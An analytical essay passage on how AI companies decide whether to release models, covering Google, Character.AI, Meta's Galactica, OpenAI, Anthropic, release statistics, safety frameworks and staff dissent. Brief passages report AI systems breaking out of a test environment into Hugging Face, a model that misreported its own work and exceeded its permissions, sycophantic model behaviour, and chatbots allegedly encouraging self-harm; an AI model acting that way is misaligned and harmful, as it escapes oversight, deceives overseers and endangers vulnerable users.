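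Google's behaviour after ChatGPT's success is better evidence. ChatGPT gave Google a much stronger commercial reason not to wait, but it did not make LaMDA any safer or fairer. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes a meeting at which Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, discussed the scores that products needed before release. Child safety still required 100 percent. She suggested that products might not need to reach 99 percent for fairness, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough.

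Google announced a chatbot called Bard, based partly on LaMDA, in February 2023. The company said that it often reassessed its conditions for release and that, given the excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. It also said that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, which may justify some of the change. But those improvements would have brought the model closer to the old fairness standard, so they were no reason to lower it. Google's executives probably did care about fairness in 2020, but they were able to insist on it because no competitor was taking their users.

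### Character.AI

De Freitas and Shazeer founded Character.AI, which lets people create and talk to chatbots that play characters, such as Socrates or a psychologist. It opened to the public in 2022. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026), the company was valued at $1 billion in 2023 and still had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2026.

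In 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. According to the lawsuit, he felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots, and the company neither told his mother nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Families in other states also sued. They argued that Google shared responsibility because the founders had developed the underlying technology there. Google says it did not help develop Character.AI's products.

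*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle to settle several of these cases in January 2026. The court filings contained no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The settlements therefore did not establish whether the chatbots had caused the deaths or whether Google was partly responsible.

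By then, Character.AI had stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. It announced the ban in October 2025, about three years after the service opened and after regulators had begun to investigate. The families' lawyers doubted the ban would work well, and worried about how a sudden end would affect young users who had come to depend on a chatbot.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging the company designed its products to attract children and put engagement before their wellbeing. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* describes a fuller version of the complaint, filed in October, with examples of chatbots insulting users and encouraging them to hurt themselves. It is not clear how these conversations came about. The company has said it prioritises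 users' safety.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the same month, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. It was losing 8 to 9 million dollars a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that forty state attorneys general then warned the bankruptcy court that the limits for minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. On 2 December the company chose a buyer for the app and business. Its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), valued the bid at over 32 million dollars, including 24.7 million in cash. Disney was to pay another 20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The buyer would not receive the accounts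 or data of users under 18, and a judge still had to approve both sales.

The founders had left Character.AI long before its bankruptcy. In August 2024, Google rehired them and licensed the company's technology in a deal worth 2.7 billion dollars. Google, which had refused to release Shazeer's chatbot, made him one of the leaders of Gemini. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) reports that he moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

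Character.AI's history supports Google's earlier refusals only in part. It suggests a realistic chatbot without strong safeguards could be dangerous to vulnerable users. But the executives' known objections concerned safety and fairness in general, and no account of them mentions teenagers becoming attached to a character. Character.AI also made its own decisions about whom to admit and what its characters could do, and Google might have made different ones if it had released LaMDA itself. By refusing even a limited trial, Google lost a chance to learn about such attachments while the technology had few users. It also lost the two people who most wanted to release LaMDA, who left for a company with fewer reviewers.

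### Galactica and the habit of sharing early

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, on 15 November 2022. The model came from Papers With Code, a Meta project that links research papers to their software, and its training data included 48 million scientific papers. *Galactica* (2022), the team's own paper, reports that the model solved 20.4 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 8.8 percent for a Google model four and a half times as large. It also reports that the model recalled equations better than OpenAI's GPT-3.

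By academic standards, the team did what it should. It published its method and results, shared the model with other researchers, and put up a website where anybody could try it. Users soon found that Galactica would write a confident encyclopaedia article about almost anything, including the history of bears in space. According to *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, a letter to AI practitioners, Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned that it could produce authoritative-looking papers full of errors. The team had taken some precautions, but these also drew complaints. In Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it’s broken and terrible*, the computer scientist Willie Agnew noted that searches for "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

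Meta took the Galactica website down on 17 November but left the model available to researchers. Yann LeCun complained on Twitter that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". He also argued that it was a demonstration, not a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant in a car (quoted in The Decoder's *Danger to science*, 2022).

A year later Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat in *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Galactica had been "absolutely a research project" with a "low-key release". She said that the gap between what people expected and what the research could do had been too big, and that Meta should have published a guide to responsible use. The release was less low-key than she suggested. Meta had advertised a model that could summarise the literature and write scientific code, and *Bigshot chief scientist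 of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022) quotes an MIT Technology Review report from the time that said the company had encouraged everyone to try it.

The habit of sharing early contributed to the trouble because it relies on expert readers. Most people who read a researcher's preprint work in the same field, expect mistakes and know how to look for them, but anyone can use a public website. Merton had noticed that scientific honesty depends on readers who can check a claim, and a student who asked Galactica about an unfamiliar subject could not check its answers. The paper's tests didn't help, since they mostly used questions with known answers. A good product manager would have asked who would use the site and what they would do with a wrong answer.

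Sharing Galactica early also brought the outside scrutiny that academics hope for. Within two days, outsiders exposed a weakness that the published scores had not made obvious, and Meta acted on their criticism. No one has documented serious harm from the few days the website was open. If Meta had instead spent a year quietly building Galactica into a product, the same fault might have reached many more people.

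Meta was more careful with its next model, Llama, in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get it, which LeCun said was because of the reaction to Galactica. Within a week, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum, and Meta could not recall them.

### ChatGPT released, Claude held back

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks after Galactica. It called the chatbot a "research preview", offered it for free, and said it wanted users' feedback to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that ChatGPT also made things up, and described the problem as hard to fix. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months.

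Anyone in a supported country could open a ChatGPT account, although OpenAI called it a research preview, which suggests an experiment with a limited number of participants. OpenAI used the label to tell people to expect faults, but it did not reduce the number of people who would encounter them. Under that label, OpenAI could also have ended the preview and said that it had learned something if the public had reacted as it did to Galactica. Because the public liked ChatGPT, OpenAI instead had a product, and it began selling subscriptions in February 2023.

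Galactica's website, like ChatGPT's, warned that the model's output might be unreliable, so warnings alone can't explain why ChatGPT stayed online and Galactica did not. Meta offered Galactica to scientists as a help with scientific writing, where an invented reference is a serious offence, and those scientists were the first to test it. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for general conversation, and a user who wanted a poem or a joke could overlook a false date. OpenAI had also used people's ratings to train ChatGPT to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Public tolerance is therefore a poor measure of safety, since people who enjoy a product may forgive its faults.

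Anthropic could have released a chatbot before either of them. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began selling access to Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

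This is Anthropic's own account, published in the month it started selling Claude, when it had an interest in looking responsible. Anthropic was also a small company with little experience of running a service for millions of people, which takes more than a model that works in a laboratory. Still, by waiting it lost the chance to be first, and the public came to associate chatbots with OpenAI. Of the companies discussed here, Anthropic best fits the picture of cautious researchers, since its founders were mostly researchers and they held back a model they could have shown off.

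Google and Anthropic both became more willing to release a chatbot after OpenAI did. Their behaviour would have looked the same to an outsider, but their stated reasons differed. Google did not want to fall behind, while Anthropic argued that its own release would now add less to the race.

### Harm before any release

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and other companies disclosed similar break-ins that summer. None of these incidents was tied to a launch date or involved a product manager.

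The people who ran such tests were often trying to find out how dangerous a model was. One would expect the cautious side to do this work, and it requires realistic conditions because a model that can't reach any real tools won't reveal much about what it would do with them. However, the more realistic the test, the more damage the model can do if the barriers around it fail. That damage falls on people who never agreed to take part and may not know about the test.

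Universities learned to deal with a similar problem in other fields. A psychologist needs an ethics committee's approval before experimenting on people, even if nobody will ever sell the result. Biologists have to contain a dangerous virus from the first day of work on it. AI companies, by contrast, mostly decided for themselves whether a test environment was secure enough, and their most formal reviews came when they wanted to release a model.

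A review before release comes too late to prevent such accidents, because it depends on test results. Before a test begins, a company needs a separate check on whether the barriers would hold if the model proved more capable than expected.

### Who gains and who answers for harm

Job titles are a poor guide to these decisions. A better guide is who gains from a release and who has to answer for its harms. The gain may be revenue, users or scientific credit, which researchers value as much as product managers value growth. Those who answer for the harms may have to pay damages, or may lose customers, their jobs or their reputations.

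Suppose a start-up worth 200 million dollars and a large, rich company are each considering releasing the same chatbot. It would earn either company 50 million dollars, but has a 5 percent chance of doing 2 billion dollars' worth of harm. Courts would make the company pay for all of the harm, up to the amount it has.

| In millions of dollars | Start-up | Large company | Large company after a rival's launch |
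|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing | 50 | 50 | 130 |
| Most it could have to pay | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected payment (5 percent) | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Cheaper choice | Release | Wait | Release |

In the last column, the large company would also lose 80 million dollars of its existing business if it left the market to the rival. The chatbot is equally dangerous in all three columns. The start-up releases it because it can't lose more than it owns, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. The large company releases it only when waiting would cost too much.

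This fits Google's refusals and its change of mind after ChatGPT. It also fits the position of De Freitas and Shazeer, who would have shared the credit for a successful chatbot at Google, while the company took most of the blame for a bad one. Character.AI had no search business to protect. Its bankruptcy shows the limit on what a start-up can pay, since the two sales would bring in less than $45 million in cash. The founders were held to account to some extent, because Garcia sued them personally, but the settlement terms are secret, so outsiders don't know what they paid, if anything.

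Galactica also fits this pattern. The team stood to gain credit from a striking demonstration, and nobody on it was responsible for what the public did with the website. Once other scientists began to blame Meta and its researchers by name, the demonstration was damaging the reputations it should have improved, and Meta took it down within days.

The distinction does not explain Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022. A young company with no established product had a great deal to gain from being first and little to lose, so it would have been expected to release it. The simplest explanation is that its founders believed a race would be dangerous, unless the model was less ready than the company later implied. Nor does the distinction explain the testers who disliked the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. They had used the model and thought something was wrong with it, but as far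 as anyone knows, they would not have gained by stopping the update or been held responsible for allowing it.

Interests do not explain the accidents of July 2026 very well. The companies believed that their test environments would hold; they did not decide that the benefits justified risking a break-in. Interests may explain why they had not checked more carefully, since a quick test benefits the company while an outsider bears much of the risk. But people can also make such mistakes when they would bear all the risk themselves.

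Almost any decision can be explained afterwards as self-interest, because "credit" and "reputation" can stretch to cover whatever the person did. A fair test would be to record in advance what each participant stood to gain or lose, and then see whether people changed their advice when they changed jobs. Shazeer's moves from Google to a start-up and back do not provide such a test, because he already wanted to release his chatbot before he left, and what he advised after he returned is not public.

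## What each culture accepts as evidence of risk

Two people who would gain and lose the same from a launch can still disagree about it because they want different evidence that a model is dangerous. Product teams tend to ask which harms they know about and what they can do about each, while researchers tend to ask how much the tests prove.

### One medical chatbot, two reviews

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to answer questions about medicines. The product team lists what could go wrong and scores each harm from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for severity. It multiplies the two scores and looks for safeguards, starting with the highest-scoring harm. The entries below are invented.

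| Known harm | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong dose for a child | 2 | 5 | 10 | Refuse to work out children's doses |
| Misses an emergency | 1 | 5 | 5 | Show the emergency number if the user mentions chest pain |
| Sends healthy people to a doctor | 5 | 1 | 5 | None for now |

After the launch, the team counts complaints and revises the list every month.

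This method is quick, and most rows of the table end with a task an engineer can do that week. But the multiplication gives a missed heart attack the same score as a needless appointment, and the list contains only harms that somebody at the meeting thought of. Complaints can also mislead the team. People are more likely to complain about a needless appointment than about false reassurance over chest pain, because those who were falsely reassured may have died or may never connect the harm to the chatbot. A team that follows the complaints could therefore make the chatbot more reassuring and more dangerous.

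If a company claims that its chatbot gets 95 percent on a medical exam, a researcher might ask whether the exam measures what the company says it does. An exam question gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results in the correct terms, while a worried parent leaves out half of them. Bean and colleagues at Oxford studied this problem in 2025 with 1,298 people and ten invented medical cases. The language models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when given the full case. People using the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not show whether they do.

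The researcher also asks whether the result holds in other languages, with misspelt drug names, or forty messages into a conversation. Strauss and colleagues point out that a model can behave differently in another company's app, which may lack the protections in the developer's own app. They found little or no published research on how widely those other companies add protections or how well the protections work. The 95 percent figure also doesn't measure what people do after reading the answer, such as whether they stop taking a medicine.

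These are good questions, but the company could answer them all and still not know whether to launch. The assessment leaves out the benefit to people who have no doctor to ask at midnight and would otherwise rely on a web forum. A researcher may also spend three months measuring a fault that one line in the system prompt would have fixed. She has to guess what users will ask, while the product team can read their questions in the logs the day after launch. Outside researchers can't see this evidence because companies keep conversation logs and incident reports private. Strauss and colleagues add that the people best placed to see harm in those records have financial reasons to play it down.

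### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose testers put 3,000 questions to the chatbot, drawn at random from the kind users ask, and find nothing wrong with any answer. The chatbot may never fail, or it may fail so rarely that 3,000 questions were too few. If it fails in a share $p$ of conversations, and the tests are independent, meaning that one failure makes another no more or less likely, then the chance of getting through $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which that chance has dropped to 5 percent:

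$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 tests, $p$ is about 0.1 percent, so the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the chatbot fails in no more than one conversation in a thousand. If the chatbot holds a billion conversations a day, it could still fail in up to a million of them.

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 tests find nothing | Failures per day in a billion conversations |
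|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1,000 |

The million is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower. The limit holds only if all billion conversations resemble the ones tested. If only one conversation in a hundred is about medicine, the test result is consistent with up to 10,000 medical failures a day, and the test doesn't measure failures in other conversations.

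Other mistakes make the test look stronger than it is. If the testers wrote 300 questions and reworded each one ten times, a chatbot that gets one version right will probably get the other nine right too. The 3,000 tests then provide little more evidence than 300 would, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises towards 1 percent. A tester who doesn't recognise a failure will also record it as a pass. The offline tests of the GPT-4o update didn't measure flattery, so running more of them would not have exposed it.

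Product staff may still consider the test passed, and they may be right. If the version already in use fails once in 500 conversations, it fails two million times a day. The new version fails at most a million times a day, so delaying it would leave users with the worse model. Most failures may also be trivial. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million would take three million answers without a failure, or 100,000 hours of checking at two minutes per answer.

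Watching a model in use is often a better way to find rare faults than more testing. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and the company gives the new version to 1 percent of its users for a day. If those users hold ten million conversations, the fault will appear in about 100 of them. Running 3,000 tests would have only a 3 percent chance of finding it even once.

The company still has to find those 100 failures among ten million conversations. If its software recognises half of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand good conversations, staff will get 50 real failures mixed with about 10,000 false alarms, which they can read in a few days. But the company can count only the kinds of failure it looks for, as OpenAI learned with users in distress.

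Monitoring works best when a failure is visible and small and the company can reverse the release. It works badly for harm that takes years to appear, and for model weights that other people have already copied. It is useless for a failure so large that it must not happen even once, such as helping somebody start an epidemic, because monitoring would detect the failure only after the epidemic had begun. For those dangers a company has to rely on evidence from before the release, even if that evidence is weak.

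### Feynman's shuttle figures

NASA faced the same problem with the Space Shuttle, which had flown only 24 times before Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman remarked that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

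Feynman compared these figures with the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Because many of those were early flights of new designs, he thought a failure rate of 1 in 100 might be possible with great care. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before the program ended in 2011, or about 1 in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate.

Feynman also described how managers misread good results. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets. On one flight, it had gone a third of the way through a seal, and officials claimed a safety factor of three because the seal could have survived three times the damage. Feynman answered that a bridge does not have a safety factor of three when a beam cracks a third of the way through. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, he argued, so any erosion meant that nobody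 understood what was happening.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They normally had to prove that the rocket was ready, but one of the company's vice presidents, Robert Lund, later told the investigating commission that they had found themselves trying to prove it would fail, and couldn't. When the evidence is thin, whoever has to supply the proof usually loses. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt "off" in April 2025 were in a similar position, though with far less at stake.

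The comparison with the shuttle fails in other ways. Feynman could check the estimates against thousands of rocket flights, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes. For ordinary faults, a chatbot produces far more data than the shuttle did, so a product manager with usage logs may know the failure rate better than the engineers do. The managers of AI companies also don't always give the lowest estimates of risk. Altman and Amodei have both called for a slower pace because of the risks.

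The shuttle's engineers also disagreed with one another, so deferring to them would not have produced a single estimate of the risk. Feynman reported that the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 10,000 and NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, while an outside consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable.

### How researchers rate the danger

AI researchers disagree at least as much. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, a response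 rate of 10 percent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake.

One survey question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania describes what looks like the same survey, in which a quarter of researchers answered 1 percent or less and another quarter answered 25 percent or more. He concludes that there is no consensus among researchers for outsiders to trust.

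The researchers were also split on which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, with 34 percent choosing a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one.

These numbers depend heavily on wording. The same researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates ought to be close, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the previous round with 2,778 researchers, found that wording had a smaller effect on answers about extinction. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

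People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer the survey. In the 2024 round, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about 34 percent of those invited.

A team at University College London asked a different question and got a very different result. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk when asked for the one thing that worried them most. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each got about 10 percent. The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take the survey in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of those invited. Its reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who opened the survey. The team had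 published its first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

The two surveys are compatible, because someone can think AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Among AI Impacts' respondents, 83 percent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and fewer than half thought the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

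O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to predict things nobody can know, which they say hides the researchers' uncertainty. They also note AI Impacts' interest in existential risk. But open-ended questions have their own bias, because respondents give the answers that come to mind first.

The London team also found that researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI. Company researchers mentioned hype more often (7 percent against 4) and jobs slightly more often (9 against 7), and almost none of them mentioned the environment. The two groups gave similar answers on whether companies should need permission to train models on people's work, with 43 percent of industry researchers and 47 percent of academics in favour. They also hardly differed on whether AI would affect some groups more than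 others.

Karanam, one of the team, writes that existential risk was about as common an answer in industry as in academia. But only 23 percent of the sample, including government staff, worked outside universities and research organisations. If they answered the open question as often as everyone else, about 30 of them named existential risk, which is too few to detect a modest difference between industry and academia.

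Neither survey provides much information about the companies that build the largest models. AI Impacts thinks their staff are probably under-represented because these companies publish less and less at the conferences it draws names from. The publication rules described earlier therefore also hide what company researchers think. Some researchers give their views outside the surveys. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent. He is one person at a company founded by people who worry about this risk, so his estimate is weak evidence of what researchers at Google or Meta think.

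AI Impacts and the London team both chose whom to survey from the names on research papers, so neither survey covers product managers. The surveys therefore can't show whether researchers think AI is more dangerous than product managers do. They only allow comparisons among researchers, whose views appear to differ much more within each sector than between sectors.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone should give such estimates. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong (Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). She was answering people such as Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considers human extinction the most likely outcome.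 In the same article, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, objected to one proposed route to extinction, an engineered virus. He said that making a virus takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that the whole process fails if any of these is wrong.

Khlaaf applies organised scepticism to a claim of danger, as Merton's norm requires. But nobody can run the experiment that would settle Soares's claim, and a company that followed Khlaaf's standard could ignore a danger until it was too late to study it. Researchers can get further by testing the steps the claim depends on, such as whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software.

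Some researchers rate danger much as a product team does. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts scored 24 risks for probability and severity over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, but only five if governments and companies took practical precautions. These scores have the same flaw as the table for the medical chatbot. The experts could agree on a score while imagining very different events, because a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars.

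### Rules written before the test

Researchers who disagree about how dangerous AI is in general may still agree on what would make a particular model too dangerous to release. A frontier safety framework turns that agreement into a rule. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In each framework, the company names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and states which safeguards must be in place before it uses or releases a model that crosses one. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reaches the "high" level in biology if it could give people with only basic training real help in making a known biological weapon.

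Writing the rule in advance makes it much harder to dismiss a result later, because the company has already promised to act on it. Medical researchers register their trials beforehand for the same reason. Product managers also benefit, because they learn months ahead what could stop a launch and can plan for it. Without a rule, safety staff have to argue for each delay from the beginning, usually a few days before the launch date.

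One success is stronger evidence that a model has crossed a threshold than many failures are that it hasn't. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer system once is capable of doing so, but if it fails a hundred times, it may be incapable, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. OpenAI allowed for this in August 2026, when it acted on Astra's possible critical capabilities without waiting for proof. The booster engineers, by contrast, had to prove the danger. But OpenAI again relied on judgement rather than the rule when it decided which safeguards were enough for a release.

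OpenAI's leaders held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though its main faults fell outside the company's 2025 framework. The framework's thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. None of them measured whether a model misreported its own work or exceeded its permissions, as Astra did.

### When a rival ignores the rule

A company loses customers if it adopts a rule that its rivals don't have. OpenAI and Anthropic have added clauses for this case.

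Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

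The reasoning is that a criminal who already has one tool gains little from a second. Suppose the chance of a major attack on hospital computers this year is 2 percent, and a rival's unprotected model raises it to 10 percent. A second unprotected model, from OpenAI, would raise it only to 11 percent and might save many people some work.

But the rival may later repair its model. The risk then falls back to 2 percent if OpenAI has kept its own safeguards, but stays near 10 percent if OpenAI has dropped them, because its model is still available. The second release therefore does harm mainly by making the first one harder to undo. OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's, which limits this harm, but not by much if the rival has almost none. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions are met, at a time when it is losing customers.

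Anthropic changed its policy more. The original version committed the company to pause training if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

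This argument is strongest if Anthropic's rivals are less careful and would not slow down if Anthropic did. Its weakness is that every company in the race can make it. If three companies are level, none has a significant lead, and all three can carry on even though each would prefer that everybody stopped. Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company may seldom have enough of a lead to pause.

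Supporters of the change can argue that an honest conditional promise is better than an unconditional one that Anthropic would break under pressure. That argument depends on whether the company would have broken it. An unconditional promise also has an effect before anyone tests it, because staff, investors and rivals plan around it. Once the promise has an exception for competition, a product manager who wants to go ahead only has to show that a rival is close behind, which is far easier than showing that a model is safe.

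The new rule allows Anthropic to wait, and the company delayed its next training run in November 2026 while competitors were close behind.

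## What staff who object can do

An employee who thinks her company is about to release a dangerous model can argue against the release or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. Voice can be anything from a remark in a meeting to a public petition. Managers listen more closely to people who could leave, so the option of exit strengthens voice, but people who can leave easily may not bother to argue first. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, keeps them in the organisation long enough to argue.

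Hirschman also noticed that some people can't escape what an organization does by leaving it. A customer who stops buying a bad car is rid of it, but a researcher who resigns over a dangerous model is still exposed to its risks. She may therefore stay to prevent something worse, and feel less able to leave as things get worse. This can be a good reason to stay, but people can also use it to justify staying in any job, however bad.

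### Bargaining power and its limits

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, argues that AI researchers have more power over the technology than chief executives do. Most technology companies can replace an engineer from a pool of thousands, but one technologist estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art AI model, although the number had since grown.

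In the most successful staff revolt at an AI company, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and overturned a decision by the board that was supposed to keep the chief executive in check. The board had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Nearly all of them wanted the same thing, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a sale of employees' shares.

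Google's staff won a dispute over military work in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, staff of Google and OpenAI later protested together against government pressure over military AI. They wrote that dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

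Objecting alone is harder, partly because staff who resign give up shares they have been granted but don't yet own. Suppose a company grants a researcher $4 million in shares, which vest, or become hers, in equal parts over four years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $3 million, or $6 million if the shares have doubled in value. Leaving therefore costs more when the company is doing well, which may be when its decisions matter most.

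A researcher who objects to a release would lose access to the company's processors if she left. Few other employers have enough compute for her work, and most of them are competing to release similar models. Her managers can also argue that if they delay the model, a rival will release a similar one within months, so they will lose customers without protecting anyone. Confidentiality terms make it difficult for her to get outside help, since she can't show anyone outside the company the test results that worry her.

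Researchers mostly use their bargaining power for purposes other than objecting. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists several reasons for changing jobs, including pay, shares in a company about to go public, compute, and influence over what the company builds. One source said Dario Amodei worried about recruits who came to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left because the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. The Information then reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself.

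But money doesn't guarantee that people stay. Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears* reports that Andrew Tulloch decided to leave Meta less than a year after joining on a package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion, a figure Meta had disputed. He reportedly waited until Meta had launched its new models. People were still speculating about whether he would join Anthropic or start a company.

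The venture capitalist is right that companies fear losing researchers, but a company can often keep a researcher by giving her more money or processors, without changing anything about a release. The essay concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, since executives control the budgets and can replace people who resign. Some researchers told Axios they expect their power to shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of building models.

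### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. He risked losing shares worth nearly 2 million dollars, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article in favour of stronger whistleblower laws.

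A non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, goes much further than a duty of confidentiality and silences the critics best able to judge the company. Confidentiality prevents a former employee from publishing secret test results, but non-disparagement also prevents her from saying that a public system card is misleading, even if everything she cites is public.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI similar powers over former employees' shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. His refusal changed the policy only after it became public, and he had to be willing to lose most of his wealth.

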